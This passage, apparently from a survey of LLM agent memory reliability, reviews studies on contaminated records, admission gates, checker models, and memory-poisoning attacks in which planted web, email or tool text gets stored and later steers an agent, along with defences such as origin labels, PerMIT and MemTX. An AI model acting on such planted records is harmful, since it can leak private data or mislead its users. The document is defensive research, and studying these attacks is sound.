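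| Model | LoCoMo-Contam: true admitted (of 50) | LoCoMo-Contam: false admitted (of 50) | MSC-Contam: true admitted (of 41) | MSC-Contam: false admitted (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 |

### Errors that nobody planted

A planted error changes one detail and contradicts the original, which makes it fairly easy to detect. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested support checks on records that two memory writers produced from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Model judges found that the conversations supported 313 of the records and did not support 78. Their labels agreed with those of human reviewers in 96% of a sample. Storing every record would therefore give a contamination rate of 19.9%.

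Liu and Zhao tried three kinds of check. The first compared each record with the passages the writer had cited. The second also used up to 12 passages from earlier conversation. The third used the same passages as the second and had the model consider each fact, relationship and qualification in the record. The table shows the contamination rate among admitted records, calculated from their results.

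| Model | Cited passages | Wider history | Wider history, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 18.9% | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 18.4% |

The best combination removed only about a third of the contamination, and most removed far less. The checks let through between 59% and 90% of the unsupported records.

According to one record, a woman named Sharon Brown was actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversation, she hoped to start an academy, and a separate remark described her friends as supportive. Each part resembles something in the history, but nothing there establishes that she had begun or that her friends were helping with the academy. In controlled tests, models accepted 65% to 88% of such unsupported combinations. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages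 with irrelevant ones, the models accepted at most 10%.

The study also helps explain why ConsistencyGate lost so many true records on LoCoMo-Contam. The writer's citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo records and 51.0% of the HaluMem records. In about 60% of these cases, the wider history contained the missing support. A gate that checks only one passage will reject many of these correct records.

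More detailed checks can cause the same problem. Liu and Zhao asked models to check valid records together with four additional details, all true. The share of records admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but barely changed with Qwen, from 99.4% to 98.1%. Small doubts about each detail apparently add up until the gate rejects a valid record.

Rejecting true records can do as much harm as storing false ones. On questions that depended on a particular record, removing the record raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and replacing it with a distorted version raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. Both kinds of failure count equally in the scores, although an agent with no record can at least say that it doesn't know.

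### When most of the store is false

Chen and colleagues tested a gate on their self-filling store. The gate admitted an answer only if the answer agreed with the majority of the existing records.

Suppose the store has nine false records and one true one. If the agent gives the true answer, the gate rejects it because most records disagree, but the gate admits the false answer if the agent repeats it. The gate therefore prevents corrections that the agent might have made on its own.

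With all five models, gated stores that began 90% false ended about 99.3% false. Without a gate, eight of the 15 matching stores lost most of their errors, but fewer than a fifth did so in the larger experiment described earlier. The gate therefore did harm, but less than the comparison with those 15 stores suggests. In stores that began 10% false, the gate helped or made no difference, because the majority of records were true.

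Chen and colleagues present this as a limit on gates like Zhang and Li's. But ConsistencyGate averages several ratings of one record against one body of evidence, whereas the majority gate counts how many stored records agree.

The results are compatible because the studies checked records against different evidence. Zhang and Li used accurate texts or a memory seeded with the correct facts, while Chen and colleagues used a store that was mostly false. In both cases the gate favoured records that matched its evidence. ConsistencyGate would presumably fail too if it searched a mostly false memory. A majority gate works well when most of the memory is true.

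Suppose the recruiter's agent has stored 2015 as Alice's graduation year three times, once from a misreading and twice from its own later answers. The recruiter now says that Alice graduated in 2012. A gate that checks this correction against the store will reject it because three records contradict it, while a gate that checks it against the recruiter's message will admit it. When a reliable person makes a new statement, their message is better evidence than the store, and a conflict with memory is a reason to investigate rather than to reject the statement.

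Chen and colleagues tested only the simplest rule. They don't claim that their result applies to A-MAC, which weighs several factors, or to MemGuard, which compares records only with others of the same kind. A more complex gate might avoid the problem.

### Why early checks do more

If a mostly false store tends to stay that way, adding verified records before errors accumulate should help. Chen and colleagues tested this by storing the true value instead of the agent's answer at some of the 150 steps. They placed these verified records at the beginning of the run, evenly through it, or at the end. Every store began with nine false records out of ten. The table shows how many of 15 stores ended mostly false for each placement. When the researchers added no verified records, seven did.

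| Placement | 5 verified records | 15 verified records | 45 verified records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Evenly spread | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Last | 6 | 6 | 7 |

With 45 verified records at the end, the result was the same as with no verified records. The result was better with five at the beginning, although a difference of one store in this table could easily be due to chance. For 15 verified records, the three schedules also ranked in the same order in a larger experiment with 220 runs per schedule.

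Simple arithmetic explains the order. Suppose a store has n records, of which F are false, so the false share is f = F / n. Adding one true record changes the share to

F / (n + 1) = f × n / (n + 1).

Adding one true record to a store of 10 cuts the share of records that are false by about 9% (a factor of 10/11), but adding one to a store of 150 cuts it by less than 1% (a factor of 150/151).

The effects of several verified records multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If nᵢ is the size of the store just before the i-th verified record, the total dilution is

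L = sum over i of ln((nᵢ + 1) / nᵢ),

and the verified records together multiply the false share by e^(−L). Let the store begin with n₀ records and receive one record at each of T steps, R of them verified.

If the verified records come first, the store grows from n₀ to n₀ + R. All the intermediate sizes cancel in the sum, which leaves

L = ln((n₀ + R) / n₀).

If they come last, the store grows from n₀ + T − R to n₀ + T while they arrive, so

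L = ln((n₀ + T) / (n₀ + T − R)).

If they are evenly spread, they make up a fraction R / T of all the steps. They therefore contribute roughly that fraction of the dilution that T verified records would produce:

L ≈ (R / T) × ln((n₀ + T) / n₀)

With 10 starting records, 150 steps and 15 verified records, the results are as follows.

| Placement | Calculation | L | False share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
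| First | ln(25 / 10) | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Evenly spread | 0.1 × ln(160 / 10) | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Last | ln(160 / 145) | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The exact value for even spacing is between 0.24 and 0.32, depending on where in each block of ten steps the verified record falls. Chen and colleagues give 0.95, 0.33 and 0.10 because they approximate each term in the sum by 1 / nᵢ.

If the 15 verified records are added first, the false share of the store falls from nine in ten to nine in 25, or 36%, so the agent starts answering from a mostly true store. If they are added last, the agent has already written 135 records. If all of those were false, 144 of the store's 145 records would be false before the verified ones arrived, and 144 of 160, or 90%, afterwards.

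The formula predicts which schedule works best, but not how many stores it will save. It gives early records about nine times the dilution of late ones, but in the experiment early records prevented four bad outcomes and late ones prevented one. It also leaves out the effect of each verified record on the agent's later answers.

This experiment used random retrieval and a store about a single fact. In a store that covers many subjects, the relevant size is probably the number of records about the subject being checked. An agent with 10,000 records but none about Alice could still benefit a lot from verifying the first few facts it stores about her.

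### A checker with different blind spots

Verification at scale needs an automatic checker, and another language model is the easiest to obtain. Asadolahi and colleagues studied when a checker can correct the grades that an agent gives its own work. For each stored attempt i, they define

- Uᵢ as the true value, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one;
- rᵢ as the agent's own grade, with error bᵢ = rᵢ − Uᵢ;
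- Vᵢ as the checker's score, with error νᵢ = Vᵢ − Uᵢ.

Their condition for a useful checker has two parts:

|Corr(ν, b)| is small, and Corr(V, U) is large.

The checker's errors should have little relation to the agent's, and its scores should reflect whether a record is true. A checker that answers at random would meet only the first requirement. An accurate checker may still fail if it makes its mistakes on the same records as the agent.

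To see why this matters, suppose the system moves each grade part of the way towards the checker's score. If α is the size of the move, between 0 and 1, the new error is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν.

The checker's error can be split into a part that repeats the agent's error and a part unrelated to it, ν = βb + η. Substituting this gives

b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη,

and since b and η are uncorrelated, the variance of the new error is

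Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

If β is 1, the first term equals Var(b) for every α and the second can only add to it, so the correction can't help. For example, suppose Var(b) is 0.2 and Var(η) is 0.1. With the best α, the correction removes two thirds of the variance when β is 0, one third when β is 0.5, and none when β is 1.

Asadolahi and colleagues call their condition necessary, but the formula supports a weaker claim. A checker with β below 1 can still reduce the variance even if its errors clearly correlate with the agent's, though the benefit is greater when the errors are more independent.

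### Looking up evidence

The researchers tested the condition on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. Before any correction, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was only 0.22. Each checker could lower grades but not change the answers.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of corrected grades with the truth |
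|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model as a critical judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Verifier that looks up evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The verifier that looked up evidence was far better than any of the model judges. Of the 144 answers that the agent had graded as correct, it withdrew trust from 123, all of which were wrong. The 15 answers that were actually correct stayed trusted. This cut the share of trusted answers that were wrong from 90% to 29%.

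Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because the two strongest often made the same mistakes (their errors had a correlation of 0.69). When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the verifier also had information that the judges lacked. Judges with no documents have little basis for grading an answer to an obscure question when they don't know the correct answer. The repeated answers from the same model had the least correlated errors in the table, but they barely improved the grades because they contained little information about the truth. The models are also out of date, and newer ones may know more of the answers.

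ConsistencyGate falls between these cases. The same model writes and checks each record, but it checks against a source text, so it doesn't have to rely on what it remembers. This should catch a random slip such as writing 2015 for 2012. If the model misread an ambiguous sentence, however, it may well repeat the mistake in all five ratings.

### Warning signs in database queries

An agent can sometimes detect a mistake without looking up the right answer. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this on BIRD, the benchmark of database questions from their study of self-grading. Their method, LUCID, withdraws trust from a stored query if it shows one of three warning signs:

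- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The query returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- The query searches for a name or other text value that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old record.

LUCID leaves the query in memory and changes only its grade from correct to incorrect. The method needs no further calls to a language model.

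LUCID produced the improvement from 54.0% to 56.9% mentioned earlier. An agent with no memory scored 52.4%. These are averages over two orderings of the questions. The gain over uncorrected grades was 1.9 points in one ordering and 3.9 in the other. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, though the interval for the smaller gain (0.2 to 3.6 points) barely did.

The warning signs missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the 649 queries they flagged were wrong. Such a method can help without finding every error. If ρ is the share of flagged records that are wrong, g the average gain from distrusting a wrong record and h the average loss from distrusting a right one, the method helps when

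ρg > (1 − ρ)h, or equivalently ρ > h / (g + h).

When ρ is 0.9, LUCID helps unless the agent loses more than nine times as much by distrusting a good record as it gains by distrusting a bad one.

These signs are only partly independent of the agent's grades. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that they are independent because they come from running the query, not from a model's opinion. However, a query that runs normally and returns plausible but wrong rows may mislead both the agent and the automatic checks.

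The recruiter's agent could use similar checks. A graduation date later than Alice's first postgraduate job would be a warning sign, and the agent could check the date against her application form. Her claim to have managed a team of twenty is harder to check, because the application may repeat it. The agent would need evidence from someone other than Alice, such as a reference from her former employer.

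## Deliberate poisoning and labels of origin

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. An attacker who plants a record can adapt it to whatever check the agent applies, for instance by writing a false source to support it.

Memory also lets an attack take effect weeks after it happens. As *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out, a monitor that checks one conversation at a time then can't examine the attack and its effect together. The planted record may also be an instruction that looks like a fact. For example, a note on how a user supposedly wants payments handled reads like any other preference, and the agent may act on it without asking.

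### How planted text reaches the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* considers an outside attacker who can only put text where the agent will come across it, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store, change the agent's instructions or pose as its user. The attack works if the agent saves the intended content and retrieves it in a later session. The study identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

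| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself |
| Standing policy | Any incoming text, under a general instruction to save what is relevant | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The instructions for summarising, and the model |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The model's judgement |

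Agents need these channels for ordinary work. The recruiter's agent uses the first channel when the recruiter asks it to remember to limit each shortlist to five names. The channels are dangerous because text from outside can trigger the same writes.

The study traces this danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which reads instructions and data as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts: vague rules about what to save, and instructions for summarising that don't separate trusted from untrusted text. The other five are in the surrounding software:

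- Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and its storage.
- All sources share one context window.
- Outside text can influence when compaction happens.
- Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own procedures treats every step that ran without error as sound, so it can build on a harmful one.

Attackers differ in how much access they need. The survey describes one attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time by altering less than 0.1% of an agent's stored collection. Other attackers need only ask the agent ordinary questions or influence a web page it visits. Some attackers word their records so that the content survives when the memory writer rewrites it.

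### How often planted records work

MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, has 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack. The researchers ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that is now old. After each task, a judge model looked for the planted instruction in the agent's memory. The researchers then opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the agent followed the planted instruction.

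| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the planted record | 34% | 67% |
| A stored record affected the later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both | 5% | 43% |

(The last row multiplies the two rates for each kind of attack and averages the results.)

Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily than OpenClaw, compacts its memory sooner and loads stored records at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The gap was widest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%.

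Rates in real use could differ considerably because, for email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as external, so the agent didn't have to find it. The study also cites reports from 2025 and 2026 of incidents outside benchmarks, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

### Screening the text

One standard defence is to screen text for signs of an attack before the agent stores it. Several tools already do this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. PromptArmor, the best of the four tools tested in MPBench, flagged 68% of the planted texts and 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

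The study's own results cast some doubt on its claim that attacks of the second kind look exactly like legitimate content. After retraining on memory attacks, another detector, PIGuard, caught 47% of them, up from 18%, while its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. Either these texts carry some detectable trace or the detector learned the benchmark's style.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a case that should be harder still, plain false statements with no instruction or trigger. The tests used Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a model wrote three short conversations that asserted a wrong answer. It wrote them in one attempt, without testing them against the system's search. The 360 records made up about 1.2% of the memory.

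Aegis checks each new record in four stages, first for malformed input, then for passwords and other secrets, then for suspicious instructions, and finally for anything a model classifier flags as dangerous. It rejected none of the 360 false records. The agent's share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

The screen is useful in some cases. It caught 83% of attacks on a separate benchmark of hidden instructions. Karunanidhi pairs this figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text that contains suspicious words, but that rate comes from a simpler version that lacked the model classifier and caught only 62% of attacks. The full version's false-alarm rate was 3.5%. In the simpler version, the stage that looks for secrets caught all of the detected attacks, because they contained text that resembled passwords. The rules against hidden instructions caught none.

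Karunanidhi argues that a better screen wouldn't solve the problem, because a false statement can be like a true one in every respect except its truth. This seems right, although the experiment tested only one screen.

### Ranking records by origin

An agent that can't tell whether a record is true can still take account of where it came from. Aegis attaches an origin label to each record when it writes it. Text from the user counts as internal, while web pages, tool output and messages from other agents count as untrusted. When the agent searches its memory, the label affects the ranking:

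score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms,

where trust is 0.7 for internal records and 0 for untrusted ones. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted record outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With Aegis's default weights (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), this margin is 0.175. The planted records repeated key words from the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the label made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the share of correct answers.

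| Contents of the memory | Label ignored | Shipped weights | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the planted records are untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Many harmless records are untrusted too | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| The evidence is untrusted and nothing is planted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The label helped in the second row even though about 94% of the untrusted records were harmless. None of the harmless records contained evidence for the answers, so ranking them lower also removed distractions, and 70% is probably better than an agent would do in practice. In the third row, the search found no evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the agent mostly declined to answer. The label's usefulness therefore depends less on how many untrusted records are malicious than on whether the agent needs any of them. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent that finds a tenth of its evidence in untrusted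 sources would lose about a tenth of the questions it can answer.

Karunanidhi describes the wider margin as a complete exclusion of untrusted records, but some planted records still got through. In the first experiment, they made up 8.8% of the search results, down from 20%. The rule evidently excluded honest evidence more thoroughly than planted records, since the attacker had tailored the planted records to the questions. Karunanidhi proposes a cap on the share of search results from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested one.

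Chen, Chen and colleagues similarly found that labelling records by origin in their self-filling store helped only when the labels correlated with whether the records were true.

### How labels pass to summaries

An origin label is of little use if the agent loses it when rewriting a record. According to Karunanidhi, Louck (2026) argues that an attacker can "launder" untrusted text in this way. The agent may summarise the text and treat the summary as its own note, or a trusted tool may repeat the text. A summary can also look harmless and still affect later behaviour, as with the hostile conversations described earlier. Derived records therefore need to inherit the labels of their sources.

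The simplest rule gives every record from a session the most restrictive label found in that session. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is impractical. Its labels have two parts, trustworthiness and confidentiality. Suppose a session contains a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted, public). The simple rule would label everything the agent stores from that session untrusted and secret, including the preference.

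AgentKernel, their proposed security layer between agents and the ordinary operating system, labels each record separately:

1. It divides the conversation into segments, each with a known source.
2. It extracts candidate records.
3. It works out which segments support each candidate.
4. It looks for the least restrictive label under which the record is still valid, within a set tolerance.
5. If several such labels exist and none is less restrictive than the others, it keeps them all.

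For example, Alice's graduation year might appear both in a private email and on a public web page. The record could be labelled (trusted, secret) based on the email or (untrusted, public) based on the page. AgentKernel keeps both labels and does not combine them into (untrusted, secret).

The labels then limit what the agent may do with a record. AgentKernel never automatically shares highly confidential records with other agents, and it marks everything retrieved from memory as data that the agent must not treat as instructions.

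Zou and colleagues give a short argument, rather than a full proof, that a record's label is at least as restrictive as the labels of all the segments it came from. They assume that the agent can reach the model, its tools and its storage only through AgentKernel, and that the first and third steps are correct. An attacker who blurs the boundary between two sources could cause a planted record to be labelled as more trusted than it should be. The simple session-wide rule avoids this error. The third step looks difficult even without an attacker, given how often the memory writers in Liu and Zhao's study cited insufficient passages. Zou and colleagues accept this risk because AgentKernel separately restricts which files and network addresses each tool can reach.

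### Storing a statement as someone's claim

A record can also include its origin, as when the agent stores "Alice said that she had managed a team of twenty". In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested a memory that stores statements from third parties only as claims linked to the person who made them.

The test used invented chats and emails for 14 users. Each user's email included one planted claim, and Spencer asked about each claim three times. The agent never asserted a planted claim as fact when its memory kept claims separate. Two other memory systems, which rewrote statements as plain notes, each failed on two of the 14 claims. An agent that read the original transcript also made no mistakes, so the important thing seems to be keeping the author of each statement visible. The agent still asserted claims tagged "unconfirmed".

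With so few claims, the difference between none and two could easily be due to chance, and a result of none in 14 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. The planted claims also didn't adapt to the defence. In one case, a claim got back in through the agent's record of events, because a true note that the user had received a notice also included what the notice said.

An agent that is cautious about third parties can lose useful facts. To check the 220 questions, Spencer gave a model the complete text and asked it to answer them. It failed on five, which Spencer attributes to its refusal to assert facts that appeared only in someone else's message, such as a relative's email.

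### PerMIT's gate and its two theorems

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter design in which the model that chooses actions can't read untrusted records. Instead, it receives a "handle", a reference that reveals nothing about their content. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted records.

Suppose the recruiter asks the agent to email Alice's graduation year to a colleague, and the year is in a document that the agent downloaded. The process is as follows:

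1. The second model finds the year, and the first model receives a handle for it.
2. The first model asks to send an email with the handle as its text.
3. A confirmation gate displays the exact text ("2012"), its source, the tool and the recruiter's request.
4. The recruiter, or a model acting as verifier, accepts or rejects it.
5. If the answer is yes, PerMIT creates a trusted copy for use with the email tool and sends exactly that text. The original stays untrusted.

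Tool output and summaries of untrusted records start out as untrusted, so the agent can't launder a record by summarising it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same typed input, the same random choices and the same schedule. The untrusted content may differ in any way. If DT is the complete record of what the system displayed and what the user or verifier decided, and Beh is the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies, then

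DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) implies Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).

Hidden content can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something in the display record.

Both theorems assume that labels match the true source, that stored records never change and that the gate displays content faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value for a tool intends that use, which may not hold when a model acts as verifier. Reasoning Integrity doesn't need this assumption, but it doesn't show that the displayed content is harmless. Each approval covers one value and one tool, not a purpose or a whole transaction, so the agent could combine two separately approved values in a harmful way.

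Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean for a single user and for runs of any length. They proved other parts only on paper, including the full treatment of batch approvals and the rules for memory shared by several users. The Lean check doesn't show that working software matches the mathematical model. They found such a mismatch in a different defence, which should have blocked outgoing messages after the agent read untrusted email. One component recorded that the session had become untrusted, but the component that controlled sending did not. As a result, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations.

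PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later leads the agent to send private information to an attacker. No attack succeeded when a model acted as verifier. When the gate accepted everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. If these rates are based on 20 cases, like those for the other defence, the verifier's decisions stopped at most two attacks per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even with no defence, so its results can't be used to judge PerMIT's security.

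In the shared version, a record becomes trusted for everyone after enough users approve it, and a panel settles disputes. The researchers calculate that a planted record has at most a 0.9% chance of passing in any one attempt if each honest reviewer has a 60% chance of catching it and at least ten approvals are required. The risk would be higher if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

### A trusted user and a false document

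Suppose the recruiter pastes in Alice's application, in which she falsely claims to have managed a team of twenty. The recruiter is honest and allowed to use the agent, and nobody has tampered with the system.

Aegis labels text from the user as internal, so the pasted claim would probably rank as trusted. PerMIT labels pasted text as untrusted, even when a trusted user pastes it, so the claim would have to pass the gate before the agent could read it. But the recruiter believes the application and would probably approve the claim, which would then count as trusted. If the recruiter had typed the claim, it would have counted as trusted from the start. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT means origin and authorisation, not factual correctness, so neither outcome contradicts a theorem.

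AgentKernel's result would depend on whether it separated the pasted text from the recruiter's own words. Spencer's approach would do best here, because its record, that the application contains this claim, would be true. In a later session, the agent could see that the claim came from Alice and might ask for a reference before recommending her for a senior post.

A label of origin can also count against a true record, as when a public web page correctly gives Alice's graduation year as 2012. Labels help only to the extent that a record's origin correlates with its truth, as it does when false records arrive mainly through channels the agent rarely needs.

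### The cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even a small side effect of a defence on each message can add up. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of simple versions of four defences on five LoCoMo conversations with no attack. Each version of the agent processed 750 turns of conversation and answered 255 questions, and Bhowmik repeated every run three times.

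| Defence | Blocked or withheld | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Check of origin | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Model that screens each turn | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% | +4.7 points |
| Model that checks each retrieved record | 169 of 7,650 records | 3.0% | +0.6 points |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 records | 4.5% | +4.7 points |

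None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't treat the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking a turn changes which records the agent extracts afterwards and accuracy varied considerably between runs. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points with the origin check, even though the check had blocked nothing.

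Accuracy also understates how often the check withholds relevant records. The model that checked retrieved records withheld at least one for 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld records, only two gave any reason for suspicion, and 26 were relevant to the question. The agent lost a correct answer in only three of those 26 cases. The model saw each record without the question or the original conversation, which may explain why it withheld so many harmless ones.

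An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to this defence. Bhowmik later found that about two thirds of the loss came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models.

The origin check didn't reduce performance on LoCoMo because it could never block anything. LoCoMo doesn't label the origin of its turns, so the system treated them all as coming from the user. The result therefore doesn't measure the check's real effect on performance. Karunanidhi's third experiment shows how much using origin labels can reduce performance when the evidence comes from untrusted sources.

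The drawbacks of PerMIT's gate are easier to see. When each of the four main models verified its own requests, it wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of the harmless ones. Two small verifier models wrongly rejected 8% to 32%. When one of these checked requests from an agent based on Kimi K2.5, the agent's combined score for seven abilities fell from 90 to 50. The agents asked for approval about once per harmless test, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would need to review that many requests or how carefully they would read them.

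## Staged commits, rollback and repair

Admission gates and origin labels let some false records through, so an agent also needs to be able to limit what those records affect and withdraw them later. Databases have long been able to make a change provisionally and undo it. Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to agent memory, and others repair errors that are already stored.

### The idea from databases

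A bank transfer changes two balances. The database treats both changes as one transaction, and they stay provisional until the transaction commits. If the program crashes between the two changes, the database undoes the first one, which is called rollback. A new record in an agent's memory would likewise start as provisional, other agents would not rely on it until it committed, and the system could undo it.

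Databases normally roll back only transactions that haven't committed. An agent's memory must also support withdrawing committed records, because the recruiter may notice a wrong date weeks after the agent saved it. By then, the agent may have used the record many times.

In a database, isolation means that transactions running at the same time do not read or alter one another's unfinished changes. At the strictest level, the result is the same as if they had run one after another.

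GAM's buffer holds new material until a topic ends. Database isolation determines who can see a transaction's records before the transaction commits. The commit doesn't depend on topics and may come after a single sentence.

### How MemTX commits a record

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that "a memory write is not a belief commit". MemTX is a software layer between agents and the memory they share. Each record includes its source, that source's authority, the writer's confidence, the period for which the record holds, who may read it, and links to the records it came from.

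A record normally moves through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. Three further states are for records that failed a check (quarantined), lost to a newer value (superseded) or have been withdrawn (revoked). If the recruiter's agent misreads Alice's graduation year, the process is as follows:

1. The agent opens a transaction. The surrounding software, not the agent, sets its risk level, and MemTX takes a snapshot of the records visible at that level.
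2. The agent stages "Alice graduated in 2015" as a tentative record. Other agents normally can't see it.
3. The agent asks to commit, and MemTX runs four checks.
   - **Evidence:** the agent's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as users and trusted tools do.
   - **Validity:** the record must apply at the current time.
   - **Conflict:** MemTX looks for another value for Alice's graduation year. If an agent committed one after this transaction opened, the new record fails because it is out of date. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also blocks records derived from revoked ones, and shared records derived from private ones.
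   - **Dependency:** none of the records it came from, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting withdrawal.
4. If the record passes, it becomes committed. At the highest risk level, it also becomes action-safe. If it fails, MemTX quarantines it and gives a reason.

None of these checks compares the record with what the recruiter said. If the agent is confident in the false date and the store contains nothing else about Alice's education, the date would pass all four.

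Checks at commit matter because the facts can change while a model is reasoning. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) extends these checks to policy changes. Its protocol records the policy the agent saw while reasoning, rereads the current data and policy at commit, recomputes the plan, and aborts if the result doesn't match the submitted plan.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and emails, while any tentative record from outside the snapshot, including one of the agent's own, is pending. The recruiter's agent therefore couldn't email Alice a rejection until it had committed or abandoned the date.

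At the highest risk level, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record. That record could be about something unrelated to the email, such as office holidays, so this rule doesn't guarantee that the facts behind the email have passed the checks.

When someone withdraws a committed record, or a transaction aborts, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines derived summaries and profiles, which it can then rebuild from the remaining sources. It also logs an obligation to reverse any tool actions that can be reversed, and lists the others as effects that have already escaped.

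Li and colleagues used a program to check that three properties hold:

- An irreversible action runs if and only if it satisfies the rules above.
- After a withdrawal, every record derived from the withdrawn one is inactive, and every derived tool action has an entry in the log.
- No committed or action-safe record has a revoked ancestor.

The program tried 10,000 random sequences of operations. It also checked every state that four records and three simultaneous transactions could reach in ten steps, using a reduced set of risk levels and record types. None of these 5,530,160 states violated a property. During this work, Li and colleagues found that their own software had missed some derived records when a transaction aborted. The exhaustive check covers only small stores, and the second and third properties apply only to links that the system has recorded.

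### Comparison with other designs

The main test has 90 cases in which agents use a shared store. In 60 of them something goes wrong, such as a tool returning a false result or an agent using another agent's unfinished note. The other 30 are harmless, so a system can't score well by blocking everything. A second set has 56 harder cases, most of which combine several faults.

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with their own versions of five published designs and with three variants that each added one MemTX feature to one of those designs. The table shows the share of cases each handled correctly.

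| Model | Main set, MemTX | Main set, best other | Harder set, MemTX | Harder set, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX's strongest competitor was usually a combination of Cordon, a system that puts tool actions into transactions, and MemTX's own repair of derived records. With GPT-5.5, this combination handled two more of the 90 main cases than MemTX, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 24 further cases about refunds, MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The other designs did in 12.5% to 50% of cases, depending on the design and the model.

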